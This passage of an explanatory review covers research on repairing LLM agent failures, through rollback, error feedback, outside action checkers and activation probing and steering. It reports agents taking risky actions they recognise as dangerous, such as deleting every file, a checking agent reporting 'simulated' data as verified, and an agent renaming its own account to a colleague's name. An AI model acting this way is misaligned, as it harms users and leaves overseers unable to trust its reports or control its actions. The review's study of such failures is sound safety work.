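| An instruction to request a search when it doesn't know | 2.0% | 45 |
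| The same instruction, with search results on request | 60.0% | 54 |
| Search results with every question | 72.0% | 34 |

The weak model did about as well as the strong one when it was given passages for every question. Real web search would probably help less, because the passages here came from pages already known to be relevant. Still, these failures could be corrected without changing the model. The earlier table doesn't show this because none of its repairs supplied the missing facts.

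The instruction to request a search is an example of containment. On its own, it prevented more than 200 wrong answers but made Qwen slightly less likely to answer correctly. It corrected failures only when a search tool could answer the requests.

Across all four models, the team labelled only 56.5% of the failures it had set out to classify with these classes. Error feedback rescued 5.4% of the unlabelled failures, compared with 16.8% of the labelled ones. When the team compared one randomly chosen repair of each kind on the labelled failures, none worked in 59.7% of comparisons.

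### Plans that survive a rollback

Rollback requires a point in the run before anything had gone wrong. To find out how often such a point exists, Wang and colleagues had Claude read 95 failed multi-agent runs in full and trace each failure to its earliest cause. The cause typically appeared less than a fifth of the way through the run and was usually a bad decision or an invented fact. In 37 of the 88 runs where a human had labeled the decisive mistake, Claude found an earlier mistake.

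In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the transcript contained evidence contradicting the error before the run ended, but agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or plan, and only four removed part of it. Typically, the new plan changed the agent's next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in a different form.

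The finding describes how detection goes wrong in failed runs, the only runs the study included, so it can't be used as a recovery rate. A run where someone caught the mistake and fixed it would probably have succeeded and been left out. Even within the sample, some agents repaired one mistake and then failed because of another.

Claude judged that restoring the agents to just before the first mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In another 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated the mistake. In the other four, the error had already spread to the agents' shared state.

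Wang and colleagues also describe a run from a different collection in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not be enough to correct this failure. The harness would also have to undo the name change in the user directory, and the agent would still have to choose the right person.

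Claude judged that an independent checker that reads the unused evidence could have addressed 74% of the failures in the 95 runs, more than any other control. It estimated that agreeing on the task and the permitted actions at the start could have addressed 67%, and checking beliefs against the environment before acting could have addressed 43%. Nobody reran the agents with these controls, and no human checked the annotations for agreement, so the percentages only suggest what to test.

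### Rollback with a reason to change

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) reran agents after a rollback on tasks where the agent gathers figures with its tools and reports a total. One program recalculates the total from the tool results, and another checks that the agent made all the required calls. Together, they caught 96% of failed runs and raised no false alarms on 63 correct ones.

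Dubey then took 55 failed runs that the programs had flagged, returned each to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and let it continue. The agent kept the evidence in its context but lost everything it had concluded from it. In one version, the agent got no message. This resampling control shows how many runs succeed just because the model produces different output on a second try. The other versions each added a message.

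| Message after the rollback | Runs recovered |
|---|---|
| None (resampling control) | 16% |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The details of the error, with values | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check accounts for about 29 points of the 45% recovery rate, since 16% recovered in the control. This message was the only one that clearly beat the control after Dubey adjusted for the number of versions tested. Dubey compared each message only with the control, so this message's lead over the general instruction could be chance.

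Giving the agent more information didn't help further. Almost half of the detailed messages (26 of 55) contained the correct total, yet those messages recovered no more runs than a general instruction to check again. The agents already had the calculator, and telling them to use it was not clearly better than saying nothing.

Over all 120 runs, naming the failed check raised success from 52% to 73% and used about one extra model call per run. The programs never flagged a correct run, so the disruption rate was zero.

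Rollback was less useful for broken tools. In 25 other runs where Dubey deliberately introduced faults, retrying fixed four of the five cases where the agent had drifted from its goal, but it fixed no other type of failure. If the tool was broken, the retry returned the same bad result. The harness could still end a loop after 10 steps instead of 30, which saved computation but did not complete the task.

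Dubey also built a statistical monitor that learns what healthy runs look like, but it did much worse on failures that arose on their own than on those introduced deliberately. Of 30 runs at a more random sampling setting, 11 failed. The monitor caught one of three invented figures, and its AUROC for separating failures from successes was between 0.31 and 0.42, below chance. Even after Dubey recalibrated it for that setting, it raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs. A five-line program that checks for a missing final answer caught all seven runs that had stopped early.

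Checking programs triggered the repairs, so the 45% recovery rate doesn't depend on that monitor. But this approach requires a task where a program can recalculate the answer. The shop could use a program to recalculate the amount of a refund, but not to determine whether the kettle arrived broken.

Dubey compares the method with AgentTether, a system that waits until a run has failed, finds the part that differs from normal runs, and restarts the task with guidance about that part. This approach suits only tasks that can safely be run twice. AgentTether repaired 59% of failed tasks in a simulated banking test, but that figure can't be compared with Dubey's 45% because the agents and tasks were different.

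### Risks the model can name

Sometimes an agent does the wrong thing even though its model has the relevant knowledge. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a command that deletes every file on a computer. A model identifies the command as dangerous when asked, but may still run it while working as an agent.

They tested this with 328 cases in which an agent had taken a risky action. A language model simulated the tools, so no real files or money were involved. Each case became three tests:

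- When the researchers described the situation and the action in general terms, every model recognised the risk in more than 98% of cases.
- When they showed the model the full record of the run, it recognised the risk in 60% to 88%.
- When they put the model in the agent's place just before the risky action, it acted safely in only 5% to 26%.

The first two results may overstate the models' ability to recognize risk. Every case was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score. But always answering "yes" can't explain the third result, because there the models had to choose an action.

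Tang and colleagues then added an outside check on each action before it takes effect. A call to the agent's model first rewrites the run as a short general description, because the models recognised risks more reliably in that form. A second copy of the model then reviews the action, and if it finds a risk, it rejects the action and explains why. The agent proposes new actions until one passes or it reaches a limit.

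| Model | Acts safely alone | With a safety prompt | With the outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 26.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

Across all eight models in this test, the average rose from 14% to 69%. A safety prompt alone raised it to 45%, so more than half of the gain didn't require a second model call. Compared with the prompt alone, the outside check added only nine percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but 45 for GPT-4o mini.

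The check can work even though it uses the same model, because judging a proposed action is a different task from choosing one. But the test measures only safety, so these figures show containment rather than recovery. An agent that the checker stops from deleting files passes even if it never frees the disk space the user asked for. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may be less likely to take actions they can recognise as unsafe.

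### Choosing a repair in practice

In Jin and colleagues' tests with Qwen, using the same repair every time worked better than having a harness try to identify the type of failure and choose a repair automatically. Always using error feedback with one fixed set of written instructions reached 45.3%. A program that chose the repair based on the text of the task reached 39.4%, and one that first predicted the cause of failure reached 40.1%.

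Switching to a stronger model only when a run ended with a visible problem, such as an error or a refusal to answer, added about one point. Once the harness was returning errors and allowing retries, 89% of the remaining failures showed no visible problem, so the switch rarely happened when it was needed.

Choosing once for each kind of task was more effective. Jin and colleagues ran both Qwen and the stronger model on 20 tasks with known answers from a benchmark, and switched the whole benchmark to the stronger model only if it scored higher. This approach averaged 57.4, compared with 53.5 for always using GPT-5.6-sol, and cost 36% less. The stronger model did worse than Qwen on some combinations of benchmark and instructions, and the trial runs caught many of them. A shop could likewise test both models on 20 old refund requests and 20 old address changes, then choose a model for each kind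 of request.

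## Why can an error that is visible inside the model resist correction?

The repairs described so far changed the model's instructions, evidence or tools, but not the model itself. Tang and colleagues found that models working as agents often took actions that the same models identified as dangerous when asked. If a probe can find a sign of the danger among the model's internal numbers, a developer could try to strengthen that sign until it changes what the model does. Researchers have tried this with several kinds of error. Their probes often found the sign easily, but strengthening it corrected few errors.

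### Reading and changing activations

A language model keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each token of text. In Qwen 2.5 7B, each list has 3,584 numbers and passes through 28 layers. Each layer computes an update from the current list and information from earlier tokens, then adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well the final token's list matches a stored list for that vocabulary token. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next.

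To build a linear probe, researchers record the activations h at one layer for cases that they have already labelled, such as dangerous and harmless messages. They then fit a list of weights w so that the weighted sum

s = w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

is high for one group and low for the other. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and s measures how far a case lies along it. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model, and it uses no information about how the activations affect the next token.

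Steering changes the activations during generation. Software adds a list v to them, multiplied by a strength α:

h → h + αv

The later layers then continue from the changed list. For a small push, the score of a possible output changes by about

α g·v

where g lists how much that score rises for a small increase in each number in h. For a push of a given size, the best v points along g. The probe's weights w depend on the labels and g depends on the later layers, so nothing guarantees that the two point the same way. A probe needs only a number that is correlated with the error, while steering needs one that the later layers use to choose the next token. Kalman's rank tests have the same separation, since adding a sensor does nothing for controllability.

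Researchers often steer along the mean difference, which is one group's average activation minus the other's. It is easy to compute, but it also comes from the labels alone.

### An example with two activations

Suppose the shop's agent runs on a model with only two activations, a and b. The agent searches for the customer again if b is above 3, and otherwise sends the refund. Activation a reflects whether the order numbers match, but no later layer uses it.

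| | Average a | Average b |
|---|---|---|
| Right record open | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong record open | 1 | 2 |

Within each group, a and b vary independently and follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.25 for a and 2 for b. A probe that uses only a has an AUROC of 0.998. But b is above 3 in only 31% of the runs with the wrong record, so in the other 69% the agent sends the refund to the wrong customer.

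The best linear probe weights each number by the difference between the group means divided by the variance within the groups. That gives 1/0.0625 = 16 for a and 2/4 = 0.5 for b. Suppose the agent is about to refund the wrong customer in a run where a = 1 and b = 1, and we push that state three units in different directions.

| Direction of the push | New a | New b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe (0.9995, 0.031) | 4.00 | 1.09 | Sends the refund |
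| Mean difference (0.447, 0.894) | 2.34 | 3.68 | Searches again |
| b alone (0, 1) | 1.00 | 4.00 | Searches again |

The mean difference is a worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.81, but it steers well because the average value of b differs between the groups. If b had the same average in both, the mean difference would also fail to steer the model.

Steering can also harm runs in which the agent already has the right record. Pushing every run three units along b would raise the share of wrong-record runs in which the agent searches again from 31% to 84%, but it would also raise the share of right-record runs with a needless search from 7% to 50%. A better method would use the probe's direction a, which is useless for steering, to decide which runs to push, and then push those runs along b.

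### Four attempts to correct missed hazards

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested steering on medical triage. They used 400 patient messages and case descriptions, of which 144 contained a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an overdose. A program counted a hazard as detected if the model's response contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count, Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%. A probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

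They tried four methods of correction:

- Concept steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts. For each case, the team overrode the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of many features, each ideally with a recognisable meaning. The team found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the top 20 at the levels typical of detected hazards.
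- Activation patching pushed the activations at layer 22 from the average for missed hazards toward the average for detected ones.
- The "truthfulness separator vector" was the same kind of mean difference at layer 23, so the last two methods were nearly the same edit.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards broken |
|---|---|---|
| Concepts for the hazard set to zero | 17 of 85 (20%) | 25 of 47 (53%) |
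| Random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 (31%) | 29 of 47 (62%) |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 (8%) | 6 of 65 (9%) |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 (20%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 (6%) | 5 of 65 (8%) |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 (24%) | 4 of 65 (6%) |

Concept steering did about as well as changing concepts at random, so the corrections probably came from disturbing the model in general. Oddly, the best setting switched off the hazard concepts.

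The autoencoder result is hard to interpret because later layers may have compensated for the edit, as Basu and colleagues suggest, or the edit may not have worked as intended. It had no effect even though it passed the activations through an imperfect reconstruction, which would normally change at least a few responses. Fixing random features had no effect either, and Basu and colleagues report no check with features known to change the output.

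The separator vector at full strength worked best of the four, raising the share of hazards detected from 45% to 56%, with a recovery rate of 24% and a disruption rate of 6%. At half that strength, a random direction corrected 3 cases and broke 9, so the choice of direction mattered. The team ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at full strength.

These counts leave out the 256 benign cases. If steering made the model recommend a doctor to everyone, it would correct every missed hazard without losing any it already caught, so the result also needs a count of false alarms. Basu and colleagues built the vector from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, so it may do worse on new ones.

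### Does a good probe mean that the model knows?

Basu and colleagues call the difference between 98.2% and 45.1% a 53-point gap between knowledge and action. The first figure is an AUROC and the second is a sensitivity, the share of hazards detected at one threshold, so subtracting them has no clear meaning.

Their results allow a fairer comparison between the probe and the model's responses. The probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly, with 15 errors. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, it detected 129 of the 144 hazards, or 90%. Its detection rate was therefore at least 44 percentage points higher than that of the model's responses.

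Much of that difference comes from the program that read the responses. It missed advice given in the third person, such as telling a care coordinator to contact the patient's healthcare provider. Qwen's measured sensitivity rose from 45% to 73% with a refined version of the program, so about half of the hazards counted as missed had been the program's errors. This leaves a sensitivity gap of 17 to 27 points.

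Basu and colleagues argue that this problem affects steered and unsteered responses equally. But they built the separator vector by comparing hazards that the program counted as detected with those it counted as missed. The vector may therefore partly represent how advice is phrased, and some of the 19 corrections may be the same advice in different words.

The probe may also have used a shortcut to reach its score, by picking up on differences between the two sources of cases. A physician wrote half of the cases, and the rest are real messages from patients in Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes.

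| Source | Hazards | Benign cases |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 132 | 68 |
| Real messages | 12 | 188 |

A probe that detected only the source would rank every physician-written hazard above every real benign message. Such pairs make up 67% of all hazard-benign pairs. In another 30%, both cases have the same source, so they count as ties. The probe's AUROC would be 0.67 + 0.30/2, or about 0.83, without any information about danger.

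Basu and colleagues report an overall AUROC of 0.982 for the probe, but not its AUROC within either source. The overall figure means that the probe misranked only about 660 of the 36,864 pairs of a hazard and a non-hazard. If all of those errors were among the physician-written cases, the AUROC there would still be about 0.93, so differences between the sources can't explain the whole result. If all of them were among the real messages, the AUROC there would be only 0.71. The real messages are the closest to actual use, but they include only 12 hazards, so even a direct measurement would be imprecise.

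The probe may also be detecting vocabulary. Its input is the average of the activations over the whole message, and its AUROC was already 0.96 at the first layer, before the model had done most of its processing. At that point the average is little more than a summary of which words occur. A message about an overdose contains different words from one about a routine appointment, and a classifier trained on the physicians' labels can learn which words matter. That is useful for a monitor, but it doesn't show that the model judged a message dangerous and then failed to act on that judgement.

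### What competes for the next token

In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. From layer 5 of 26 onwards, a probe on the model's activations separated the two kinds of question perfectly (AUROC 1.000). But when the team added the mean difference between the two kinds of question to the activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers.

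To find out why, they converted the activations at the last layer directly into predictions. For the Norlandia question, the model gave about 99% probability to "Nor", the first piece of the invented name. They found that most of the activations there copied the name from the question. The part outside the detection direction was typically about 12 times as large as the part along it. Removing the detection signal barely changed the prediction.

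The signal also had the wrong effect on the output. The detection direction lowered the scores of refusal words such as "fictional" and raised the score of "The", which begins many made-up answers.

Copying is only a partial explanation, because it dominated even more strongly when the question was about a real place. It can explain why the detection signal has little influence in general, but not why the model answers questions about invented places instead of refusing them.

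Galeone and colleagues contrast this with an error that was easy to correct. When they asked for data in JSON, a standard text format, the model always wrapped it in unwanted formatting marks. They subtracted the output weights for those marks from the output weights for the opening bracket of clean JSON. The resulting direction detected the unwanted formatting, and adding it in the last layers removed the formatting from every response. The added vector was only 0.6% of the size of the activations, and none of 100 random directions worked. This direction has a short causal path because it directly raises the score of the correct first token.

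An agent's actions usually need more than one correct token. *ASA* (2026), a study of agents that call tools, points out that a probe can almost perfectly separate requests that need a tool from those that don't, yet the agent may still not make the call. The harness recognises a call only if the model writes a particular marker followed by correctly structured JSON. If the model writes its request to search the customer database as an ordinary sentence, the search won't run, even when a probe can detect that it's needed.

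### Measuring the angle

Galeone and colleagues also measured the cosine between directions that detect invented things and one that produces refusals. A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are at right angles. They built the refusal direction from the model's output weights by averaging the weights for words that begin refusals, such as "No" and "cannot", and subtracting the average for words that begin ordinary answers, such as "Yes" and "The".

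For one detection direction, they did the same with cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and confident ones such as "Paris". Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.12, and the mean difference's was −0.06. Two unrelated directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine of about ±0.02.

The value of 0.12 may come from the word lists. "I" counts in favour of both directions, "The" counts against both, and "It" counts in favour of one and against the other. If the output weights for different words were at right angles and equally long, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11. Galeone and colleagues found values between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models and argue that the agreement rules out an effect of word choice, but they used the same lists for every model. The value of −0.06 doesn't depend on a shared word list, so it is better evidence that the two directions differ.

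A small cosine is also weak evidence that two signals are unrelated. The two detection directions separated real from invented things almost equally well, yet the cosine between them was only 0.11. With thousands of activations, there are many different ways to detect the same thing.

*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) counted a tool as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. By this measure, four small models made the wrong choice about calling a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions. Probes could often detect both whether a tool was necessary and whether the model would call it, but in the late layers the two probe directions were nearly at right angles. The researchers also traced individual questions and concluded that most mistakes arose between recognising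 the need and making the call. The tracing is stronger evidence for this than the angle, because the directions of two probes for the same property can be just as far apart.

The angle also doesn't predict behaviour. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 but refused every question about an invented thing. Galeone and colleagues conclude that developers can't use the cosine to determine whether steering will work.

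### A 15-degree rotation

They did get a partial correction by tilting the word-based detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction:

v = cos 15° · d_detect + sin 15° · d_refuse = 0.97 · d_detect + 0.26 · d_refuse

where d_refuse is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to d_detect. They tested it on 115 questions that they had not used to choose the angle.

| Questions | Without steering | With the rotated direction |
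|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented (30) | 40% refused | 73% refused |
| Invented but plausible (30) | 13% refused | 60% refused |
| Real (55) | No false refusals | One false refusal |

The test shows that steering helped, but not that the rotation did, because Galeone and colleagues did not try the unrotated direction on these questions. In an earlier comparison on 20 invented things, the model refused 12 without steering, 17 with the unrotated direction and 18 with the 15-degree rotation, and the difference of one refusal between the two directions could easily be chance.

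The unrotated direction therefore steered the model, even though its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.12. In a larger test, it cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. The mean difference detected invented things equally well but made the problem worse. A developer would have to test each direction to learn whether it helps.

### From the best probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole series of directions on three somewhat larger models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They computed each direction as

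w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary within each group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a number they chose. With a small λ, the formula gives most weight to differences that vary little within a group, like a in the two-number example. As λ grows, the direction approaches the mean difference.

A stronger push can have a larger effect simply because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all the directions at strengths that produced the same side effect, measured by how much each push changed the model's next-token predictions on 200 unrelated sentences.

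The team tested two properties: whether an answer is true and whether a review is positive. Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a group, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The mean difference was a much worse probe, at 0.60 to 0.89. The best steering directions were closer to the mean difference. This held for both properties in all three models, and in 59 of 60 combinations of property, model and layer when the team repeated the test at ten layers.

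For truthfulness, steering along the best probe direction had only 21% to 64% of the effect of steering along the mean difference. Sadeghi and Becker could largely predict this from two measurements. The cosine between the probe directions and the mean difference was 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along the probe directions only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong as one along the mean difference. If only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the output, the extra strength can't fully make up for the low cosine. Predictions made this way correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher for every model and property.

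For sentiment, however, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and directions between the two steered 27% to 56% better than the mean difference. This was partly because the team had trained the probe on longer texts than it used for steering. When the team matched the texts, the in-between directions lost their advantage in two of the three models.

Matching the texts also changed one truthfulness result. In Gemma, the steering effect of the mean difference fell by about two thirds, and a direction near the best probe then steered 1.3 times as well. The best direction for steering was still closer to the mean difference than the best probe was, but the mean difference was no longer a good choice.

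The truthfulness effect is the change in the margin between the model's score for the true answer and its score for the highest-scoring false one. The margin can shift toward the true answer while the model still gives a false one, so these percentages are not correction rates.

Probes also transferred between models more reliably than steering directions did. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map from one model's activations to another's and used it to transfer directions. A transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the target model's own above-chance AUROC, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The comparison is rough because the two percentages measure different things and the map was imperfect. Still, it suggests a company changing models may be able to keep its monitor but have to rebuild its steering.

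### Abstaining instead of correcting

Sadeghi and Becker also studied wrong answers. They asked the same three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know", and sampled five more answers to each question. They called an error confident if the model repeated it in at least four of the five samples, and uncertain if it did so in at most two, as long as none of the answers was correct. If at least one sample was correct, the model could produce the right answer.

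They then steered the models toward "unknown", using the mean difference between questions with and without a correct answer among the six.

| Effect of steering | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors: rise in abstentions | 44 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| The same with a random direction | 7 points | 9 points | 1 point |
| Confident errors: rise in abstentions | 5 points | 4 points | 2 points |
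| Correct answers: rise in abstentions | 7 points | 3 points | 1 point |
| Errors with the right answer within reach: became correct | 11% | 3% | 3% |
| The same with a random direction | 6% | 6% | 9% |

Steering contained many of the uncertain errors but corrected almost none. Even when the model could produce the right answer, steering toward "unknown" did no better than a random push, though each model had only 33 to 71 such errors. Confident errors, which users are least likely to question, barely changed.

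The team also tried steering the models only on questions that a probe had flagged, as in the two-number example. In Llama, this reduced the loss of correct answers from 7 points to 2 and kept 65% of the gain on uncertain errors. In Qwen, it reduced the loss from 3 points to 0.8 and kept 84% of the gain. In Gemma, steering on every question had made only five correct answers wrong, and steering only on flagged questions prevented one of those losses.

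### How far the negative results extend

The three main studies used models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Galeone and colleagues found the same geometry in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, but its output was harder to steer. One comparison can't establish a trend, and larger models could be harder or easier to steer.

Most of the edits also added one fixed direction to the activations. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried 29 versions of this on medical exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B, aiming to correct errors on questions that the model usually got right. None of the versions reliably raised accuracy. Liu had first used the software to steer refusals, which confirmed that it worked. In the exam tests, the edits changed 38% to 56% of the answers, but they introduced about as many errors as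 they corrected, or more.

Liu suggests that the error signal shares directions with the computation the model needs to answer correctly. Removing the error direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had no clear effect. In the two-number example, the model would also use b to work out the refund amount, so a push that stops the wrong refund would also spoil correct ones.

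The errors were only faintly visible in this case, though. The probe distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu also trained an edit that could adapt to each case. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so edits aren't limited to what a fixed direction can achieve.

The choice of direction can make a large difference even among probes. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B conflicting instructions and tried to steer which one it followed. The direction that best separated the cases raised the study's success rate only from 0.132 to 0.156, while an average of four probes, each trained on a different conflict, raised it to 0.530. Conversely, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes directions that make a model perform a task even though the standard method for converting activations into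 words does not reveal the answer.

If an output depends on the activations, then g is not zero and some direction will change the output. The negative results therefore mean that these methods either found no useful direction or found one that did too much damage. Some agent decisions clearly have a useful direction. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) found one that controls whether a model calls a tool, and it also worked for other tools and kinds of request.

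A model's choice of action may be harder to steer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a model that writes out its reasoning before it acts. The model had to cross a small grid, collect a key and unlock a door. In three of its failures, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way but still tried to move in that direction.

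A probe could predict fairly well how settled the model was on an action from the activations for the last 12 tokens of reasoning. Pushing those activations toward a chosen action worked in 3.6% of cases, the same as pushing them in a random direction. Replacing all of them with activations from a different decision produced that decision's action in 20.8% of cases. The probe measured how settled the choice was, not which action the model preferred, so it was not an obvious guide to changing the action. The edit also left the earlier reasoning in place, and the model could still draw on it.

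Changing the text worked far better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence to the model's reasoning claiming that its second choice was correct. The model always switched to that action when it had given less than 70% probability to the action it would otherwise have taken, and it switched in 62.5% of cases when it had given that action at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases. The added sentence works for wrong actions as well as right ones, so whoever writes it has to know which action is correct.

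## When has changing the model's internal state corrected the error?

Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, used a probe instead of a person to choose the answer to steer a model toward. This raised accuracy on all eight models they tested, though by very different amounts.

### Binding errors

To answer a question about a list, a model has to keep track of which entry belongs to which name, which is called binding. A prompt in the experiment might list pairs such as "pilot: sign", "baker: count" and "clerk: pack", continue with irrelevant text, and end with "The task for baker is:". The right answer is "count", and "pack" would be a binding error. The shop's agent would make the same kind of error if it read two orders correctly and then refunded one customer the price of the other's kettle.

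The software pairs names and tasks at random for every prompt, so the answer can't come from the model's training data. The probe reads the activations at the last token of the question and picks one of 25 task words.

Ravulapalli and colleagues first tested 16 open models with eight pairs per prompt. Two models made too few errors to analyse. When the other 14 answered wrongly, the probe identified the right word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for random guessing among the eight words in the prompt. Averages for individual models ranged from 8% to 65%.

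A probe could score above 12.5% by using something other than the binding, such as which word came last. To check this, the team kept the list fixed and asked about each name in turn. The probe's output was the right word about half the time, so it did depend on the question.

The probe can also flag errors. The score is the probe's confidence in the word it picks, with a minus sign if the model wrote a different word. For example, if the model writes "pack" and the probe picks "count" with 70% confidence, the score is −0.7. A low score suggests an error. The AUROC of this score was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence. Without the sign, the probe's confidence was no better than the model's, because the probe can have high confidence in the right word when the model writes a wrong one.

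Entropy, a simpler signal that needs no probe, measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers. It did almost as well as the disagreement score, which led by only 0.025 (95% interval −0.025 to 0.078). But entropy doesn't indicate what the answer should have been, so it can't provide the target that steering needs.

### Steering toward the probe's answer

For each task word, the team averaged the activations over training prompts where that word was the right answer. When the probe and the model disagree on a new prompt, the software changes the activations at the last token to

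h → h + α‖h‖ · (μ_probe − μ_model) / ‖μ_probe − μ_model‖

where μ_probe is the average for the probe's word, μ_model is the average for the model's word, and α is 0.5. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. Nobody has to know the right answer to the new prompt, although training the probe and computing the averages takes labelled examples.

The vector added to the model's activations is 50% as long as the activation vector, compared with 0.6% for the one that fixed the JSON formatting in Galeone and colleagues' test. Adding a random vector at the 50% length corrected between 2% and 18% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and made between 4% and 29% of right answers wrong.

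The steering test used six pairs per prompt and a longer stretch of irrelevant text. Accuracy rose by an average of 16.8 percentage points (95% interval 6.6 to 28.0). The last column shows the results when the researchers steered toward the right answer instead of the probe's answer.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers broken | Rescued when given the right answer |
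|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 32.3% | 75.2% | 67% | 7% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32.3% | 69.3% | 65% | 21% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 48.7% | 76.0% | 63% | 11% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 47.2% | 29% | 21% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.0% | 41.5% | 31% | 36% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 24.7% | 28.7% | 10% | 14% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 88.7% | 90.7% | 38% | 3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 89.0% | 89.7% | 52% | 6% | 100% |

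For Qwen2.5-1.5B, steering toward the right answer corrected 94% of errors, but steering toward the probe's answer corrected only 31%, so the main limit was the probe's accuracy. For DeepSeek-Coder, steering toward the right answer corrected only 18%, because changing the activations at the steered layer has little influence on what this model writes.

Steering can help only if the probe's answers are better than the model's. When answers are one word long, a program could print the probe's word instead of steering, but the paper doesn't report how the two compare. The experiment is more useful as evidence that, in most of these models, changing the activations that the probe reads can change the answer.

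### How different is this from the failed attempts?

Steering improved Qwen2.5-7B's performance on binding by 11 points. Basu and colleagues' best vector produced the same gain on medical triage in a Qwen model of the same size, but they counted that result as a failure. Although the triage gain is less certain, the two studies' conclusions differ more than their numbers do for Qwen2.5-7B.

Ravulapalli and colleagues list several differences that might explain their better overall result. They chose a target for each prompt instead of using one direction for every case, selected the layer for each model on separate data, and compared the push with matched controls. They didn't test their method on the triage or hallucination tasks, so they don't know which difference matters, if any.

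Binding requires a separate target for each prompt, since no single direction can turn "pack" into "count" and also "count" into "pack". The lack of separate targets is less likely to explain why steering did poorly on triage, where every missed hazard needs the same kind of change, toward recommending care.

The choice of layer is a more plausible explanation. When the team repeated the test on eight small models without choosing the layer separately for each, steering corrected 25% to 59% of errors in the four Pythia models but at most 19% in the other four. Even steering toward the right answer corrected no more than 38% of errors in those other four.

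The probe also stopped working when a later instruction changed the list by giving the baker a new task, with accuracy close to guessing on the model's errors. Stating in the prompt that later instructions replace earlier ones didn't help the model. An agent's information often changes, for example when a customer corrects her order number.

Putting the probe's answer back into the prompt, just before the question, raised accuracy by 20.5 points on average across six models, though the one model that was already right 94% of the time lost five points. DeepSeek-Coder gained 41 points, compared with only four from steering in a somewhat different test. An error that steering at one layer barely corrects can therefore be easy to correct through the prompt.

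### An agent that asks needless questions

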